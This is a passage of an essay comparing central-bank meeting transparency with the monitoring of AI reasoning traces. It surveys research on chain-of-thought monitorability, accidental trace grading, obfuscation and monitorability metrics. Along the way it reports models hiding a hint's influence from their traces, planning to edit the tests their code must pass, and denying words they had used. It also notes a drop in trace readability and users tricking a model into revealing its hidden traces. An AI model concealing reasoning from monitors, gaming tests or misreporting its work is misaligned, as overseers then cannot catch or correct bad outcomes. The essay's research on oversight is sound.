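The words in a trace might not reflect the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman describe the possibility that a trace serves as scaffolding, in which producing more text gives a model more computation, whatever the text is about. OpenAI once told GPT-6 Astra to think about anything except the trivia question it had to answer. Its trace described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and its answer was correct. But a trivia question mostly requires recall, so the example doesn't show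 that the model could solve a problem that takes pages of working while writing about something else.

### What would count as a pre-meeting?

Committee members can hold a pre-meeting as casually as over dinner or in a chat in a colleague's office, but what counts as a pre-meeting for a model depends on what the monitor reads.

If the monitor reads only final answers, the trace can play this role. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. In 55 percent of the cases where the trace acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer didn't mention it. This resembles the former governor's advice to argue in the meeting and show unity in public. A monitor that read the traces would have caught these cases, but in 12 percent of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged it.

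In those cases the influence operated in the model's activations, which are an imperfect match for a pre-meeting because no second person is there to object or learn anything. A model can also do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write something down, whereas Swank and colleagues assume that two governors can meet freely and settle anything they like.

Developers may be raising that limit. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before it writes each piece of text. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. OpenAI says it is quite confident that design changes don't explain the model's greater control over its trace, but it's still unclear whether those changes help the model reason without writing.

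Messages between agents are a closer match. One of OpenAI's tests includes a message board with unauthorised instructions, to see whether an agent that finds the board will follow them. If two agents agreed on a plan on a board like this and each then wrote an innocent-looking trace, they would be acting much like the governors in the model. But a developer who knew about the board could read it, while the public can't hear what governors say to each other over lunch.

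Unrecorded reasoning does a different kind of harm in a monitored model than in a committee. When a governor persuades the chair in private, the decision still benefits from the argument, and the public loses only the record. A model's answer likewise benefits from any reasoning in its activations. But developers monitor models to catch reasoning that leads to bad outcomes, and that is when they most need the record.

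### Developers also have reputations

Researchers who write about AI monitoring seem to have made little use of the economics of transparency. Mehta compares the monitoring notice to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave better when they know someone is watching, and was surprised to find so little sign of it.

The argument closest to Greenspan's comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) declines to recommend that companies publish their models' traces, arguing that publication would create pressure to "sanitize" them. Korbak and colleagues had raised a similar concern, that companies would train traces to look safe to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment. Greenspan feared that FOMC members would censor themselves, whereas here the company would change the model's reasoning through training to protect the company's reputation.

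Like the Fed in 1993, the companies have other reasons to prefer secrecy. Davies and Bearman point out that competitors could use published traces to train their own models. The warning may still be right, but these other reasons make it more important to have evidence for it.

Career concerns may therefore describe developers better than they describe models. A company wants outsiders to think it competent and careful, and they have to judge it by what it discloses. Davies and Bearman expect that if companies regularly reported how monitorable their models were, letting monitorability decline would damage their reputations. This would be a discipline effect in the terms of the FOMC studies. Davies and Bearman also give a reason to doubt it, which is that OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable drew a good deal of scrutiny, but the company released the model anyway.

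The finding about newcomers might also apply to companies. A young company with no record of safety would gain the most from traces that look harmless, while an established one might be able to admit to a troubling trace without losing much trust. Nobody seems to have tested this.

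## Ways to read reasoning traces while keeping them informative

A developer that relies on reasoning traces has to decide whether to use them in training, who may read them, and how to notice when they become less informative. Most of the options have a rough counterpart in central banking, which makes them easier to picture. But the counterparts provide little evidence that the options work, because models, unlike central bankers, don't have careers to protect, and hardly anyone has tested the central bank rules.

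| Choice | Nearest central bank rule | What the resemblance is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Read traces but don't score them | The Fed's unpublished transcripts before 1993 | Illustration only, since most members didn't know about them |
| Score only the answers | The European Central Bank's publication of decisions without votes | Some support, from the experiment with students in Zurich |
| Show users a summary and keep the raw trace for monitors | Minutes that don't name speakers | Illustration only |
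| Separate a private trace from a public explanation | The Bank of England's split sessions | Illustration only |
| Limit who reads traces, and when | The Fed's five-year lag | No support where models are concerned, a little where companies are |
| Track monitorability from model to model | None | None |

### Reading traces without scoring them

Leading developers broadly agree that they shouldn't punish a model for what it writes in its trace. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum advised companies, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". OpenAI's policy is to "avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning" during reinforcement learning, according to an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*.

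A developer can still act on what it reads. Suppose a monitor finds a model planning to edit the tests that its code has to pass. If the developer locks the test files instead of penalising the written plan, this kind of cheating no longer works, whether or not the model writes about it.

Companies that announce this policy have had trouble following it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally let the reward process see the traces of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8 percent of training episodes. This was at least the second such incident at the company. According to AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic said it was unsure how large the effect was but acknowledged that the error might have affected the model's opaque reasoning and its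 ability to keep secrets.

Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, praised OpenAI in the same post for apparently avoiding the mistake. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the mistake too. In some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the models that scored attempts could see the reasoning traces. OpenAI discovered this with a new automated system. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A Redwood researcher who read an early draft of the analysis mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

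This is better news than Google's small training run, in which the share of unmentioned hacks tripled. But a scorer that can see a trace doesn't necessarily mark it down for admitting to a hack, so the pressure in OpenAI's runs may have been weaker. The lapses also matter more at companies that rely more on readable traces. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on them, while OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that its models are safe enough to train or use.

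Even a developer that never scores traces can favour less candid ones when it chooses which model to release. If it trains ten versions of a model that all cheat equally often and releases the one whose traces mention cheating least, it has picked the version that conceals the most cheating. Korbak and colleagues suggest using measures of monitorability in such decisions instead, which would favour the version whose traces best predict what it does.

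### Scoring only the answers

OpenAI had proposed a simple safeguard of letting the scorer see a model's outputs but never its trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows that this can still produce traces that hide bad behaviour, because training on the outputs also affects the traces.

The researchers tested two mitigations and found that they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. This is encouraging because competing companies would find it hard to keep using a safeguard that made their models less capable. It is not yet known how well the mitigations work in the largest training runs.

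It is also unclear how much this spillover matters in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked two of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. OpenAI warned that these were only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently. GPT-6 Astra was later found to be markedly less monitorable, but nobody has shown that spillover from scored answers was the cause.

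The comparison with committees gives this choice some support. In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, students discussed a problem most honestly when the observer saw only the group's decision. But that observer could not reward or punish the discussion, whereas scoring a model's answer also changes the parameters that produce its trace. A developer can reduce this problem by scoring results that a program can check, such as whether code works, instead of whether an answer sounds honest.

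### Summaries for users, raw traces for monitors

Companies can also show customers a summary of each trace, written by another model, instead of the trace itself. They can then make the summary polite and remove dangerous details without training the reasoning model to make its traces look good.

The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing raw traces because it fears companies would sanitise them. Korbak and colleagues share that worry, but they add that users who could see the traces might notice problems and report them, so they make no recommendation either way.

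Customers don't always accept this bargain. When detailed reasoning disappeared from AI Studio, Google's tool for software developers, some protested in a forum thread called *Massive Regression*, which drew more than 100 comments. One participant said they had found many ways to trick the model into still revealing its raw trace. If this is common, traces that a company hides may become public and embarrass it anyway.

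In its 2025 study, OpenAI could compare its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open-weight models from other companies because those models' full traces were available. If every company released only summaries, outside researchers would need special permission to make such a comparison.

A summary can also omit the most important sentence. At the Fed, historians can eventually compare the minutes with the transcript, but a company's raw traces usually have no release date. A trusted outsider could compare the summaries with the raw traces without waiting for a public release. Suppose the outsider tests 200 runs in which the model is known to have cheated, and a monitor detects the cheating in 190 of the raw traces but only 80 of the summaries. The summaries might still help users follow an answer, but they would be a poor way to check the model's honesty.

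### A private workspace and a public explanation

A model can also write two texts itself, a working trace and an explanation for the user. OpenAI has described the trace as a private space where training doesn't punish the model for its thoughts, though OpenAI's monitors still read it.

OpenAI's experiments with follow-up questions suggest that the explanation can't replace the trace. After a model answered, the researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" while its earlier trace was still available to it. Monitors detected more when they could read the new trace the model wrote before replying, but improved less when they saw only the reply. This suggests that the models revealed more in their traces than in their replies.

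These results are preliminary, but the method is attractive because developers need to run the extra computation only when something looks suspicious. Asking the model repeatedly improved monitorability further. But if training later punished incriminating replies, models could learn to leave useful information out of these replies too.

Reasoning traces that are left alone during training can also become hard to read. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has read many of OpenAI's raw traces and found that odd uses of words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became much more common during training. As 凤凰网科技 reported in August, Schoen estimated that these words had roughly their normal English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. He thought this happened because nothing in training pushed the traces towards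 standard English.

Schoen also noticed that models seemed to distinguish between an analysis channel and an output channel, using phrases about "crafting" a message for the output channel. When a user asked in the chat why the model kept writing "illusions", it would deny having used the word. A model's explanation can therefore be sincere in some sense and still be a poor guide to its trace.

Committee members can speak freely in the Bank of England's unrecorded first session, but their colleagues still have to understand them. A model's private trace only has to be useful to the model, so not penalizing its content may keep it candid without keeping it readable. A small reward for plain English might help, provided the model can't get it by leaving out awkward facts. That would mean scoring the trace during training, which is one reason to allow exceptions to the ban on scoring.

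### Who reads the traces, and when

A publication lag makes FOMC members' remarks less likely to affect their careers. A delay doesn't help preserve a model's candor if training eventually uses its traces. If a company stores a model's traces for five years, removes those that mention cheating, and trains a new model on the rest, the new model learns from examples that don't mention cheating, just as it would if the company had used them the next day.

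A lag might still make the company more open. Traces from a model that has been out of service for years would embarrass its developer less and teach competitors less. Researchers could use them to check old summaries and safety claims, much as economists used the Fed's transcripts. These checks would come too late to catch a model misbehaving now, but they would give the company a reason to be careful about its claims.

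In the meantime, a few outsiders can see some of the raw traces. Schoen could read them because Apollo works closely with OpenAI. AISI, which tests models before release, has seen enough of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning to compare its style with that of an earlier model. Redwood Research has reviewed OpenAI's analysis of its accidental scoring and offered to do the same for other companies. Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, but testers can look for dangerous abilities without reading the raw traces.

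Letting evaluators choose which traces to read is much more valuable than letting them review only a company's report. They can notice a weak argument in the report, but with the traces they can also find problems the company missed. In either case, evaluators who need the company's permission may hold back criticism for fear of losing access, so career concerns could affect the people who read traces even if they don't affect the models.

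### Tracking monitorability from one model to the next

To find out whether any of these precautions work, a developer needs to measure monitorability in the same way for each new model. *Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 study, uses a score that multiplies two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of runs with misbehaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without misbehaviour that it does not flag. The examples below use invented numbers.

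| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every run | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags runs at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Reads the traces of an informative model | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Reads the traces of a less informative model | 60% | 95% | 0.57 |

A monitor can't get a good score by always raising an alarm. The score also doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it compares a model that often cheats with one that rarely does more fairly. But this also means that when misbehaviour is very rare, most of the alarms from even a monitor that scores 0.90 will be false.

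OpenAI built 13 tests of this kind, which together cover 24 environments. In April 2026 it released most of the datasets and the scoring code (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can now run the tests on models with visible traces, but they still need the developer's help to test most of the leading models.

The tracking has already detected a change. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models' reasoning was generally easy to interpret and monitor, and that models had little control over their traces. Later that year, the company's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra's traces revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' traces did, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. That post also complains that OpenAI has no promising backup if traces stop being useful, though the company is investing in other methods.

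Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish such results and to use them when deciding what to train and release. They suggested, for example, returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist signed their paper. OpenAI reported Astra's decline but released the model anyway, so publishing a score evidently doesn't settle what a company should do about it.

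One option is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. OpenAI found that this could roughly match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, with traces that were easier to monitor. It uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation and the slight loss of capability that sometimes results. OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once and didn't count the extra time users would have to wait, so the true tax could be higher.

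Developers could also estimate, before a model is finished, how much of its reasoning it will be able to leave unwritten. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks every leading company to publish how its models' skill at predicting text relates to the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has already done this. Companies could base the estimate on this relationship if it is stable.

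Beyond measurement, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its traces much less readable. It also recommends designs in which long reasoning requires a written trace, at least until researchers can read a model's internal activity equally well. If GPT-6 Astra passes information through the same layers repeatedly, as the press has reported, OpenAI has moved away from such designs.

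### The case for scoring or publishing traces

Leaving traces unscored gives up information that could improve a model. Suppose a model correctly says that two medicines are safe together, but only because it has confused one of them with a third. Scoring only the answer rewards this mistake, and the model may repeat it in a case where it endangers a patient. Process supervision, which scores the steps as well as the result, could correct the reasoning directly.

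Korbak and colleagues think process supervision might make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose answers are hard to check. They and the Frontier Model Forum accept that it could be worth some loss of monitorability. But if a model's traces stop containing bad reasoning after such training, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to leave the bad reasoning out. To tell which, a developer would need other evidence, such as how the model behaves on tasks where bad reasoning leads to visibly wrong actions.

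Another kind of score may avoid much of this problem. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when you learn another:

I(T; A) = H(A) − H(A | T)

- T is the trace and A is the model's output.
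- H(A) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the trace.
- H(A | T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose a model gives a safe answer half the time and an unsafe one half the time. The uncertainty about which it will give is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. If the trace lets a reader predict the kind of answer correctly 90 percent of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the trace provides 0.53 bits. If the reader is right only 60 percent of the time, the trace provides 0.03 bits. A reward based on this measure encourages the model to put more into its trace, whereas a penalty for incriminating statements encourages omissions.

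Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried this on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had shortened them or taught the model to evade a monitor. All three became easier to monitor. The method also helped with models whose traces were undamaged, and monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

However, a trace can predict an answer without explaining it. A Reserve Bank president who says only "I support the rise" tells her colleagues how she will vote but not why. The researchers did find that the traces became more relevant to the final answers, which is somewhat reassuring. Their models were test cases, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on the most advanced models. Even so, the results suggest that a ban on all training of traces may be too broad.

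The argument for publishing traces is more about accountability than training. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations, and argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. If an agent breaks into someone's systems, they may reasonably want to know what it wrote while doing so. A summary from the company responsible is unlikely to satisfy them or a court.

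Full publication would put the most pressure on companies to make traces look harmless, so the traces could lose much of the information the public hoped to get from them. Giving investigators confidential access after an incident would create less pressure, though companies would still know that their traces might be used against them. But this wouldn't let ordinary users see any more than they do now.

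Investigators can read a trace only if the company has kept it. Economists could study the FOMC's meetings from before 1993 only because the Fed had kept its transcripts, whereas the Bank of England had wiped its tapes. A rule could require companies to keep raw, unedited traces for a fixed number of years without requiring them to score or publish the traces.
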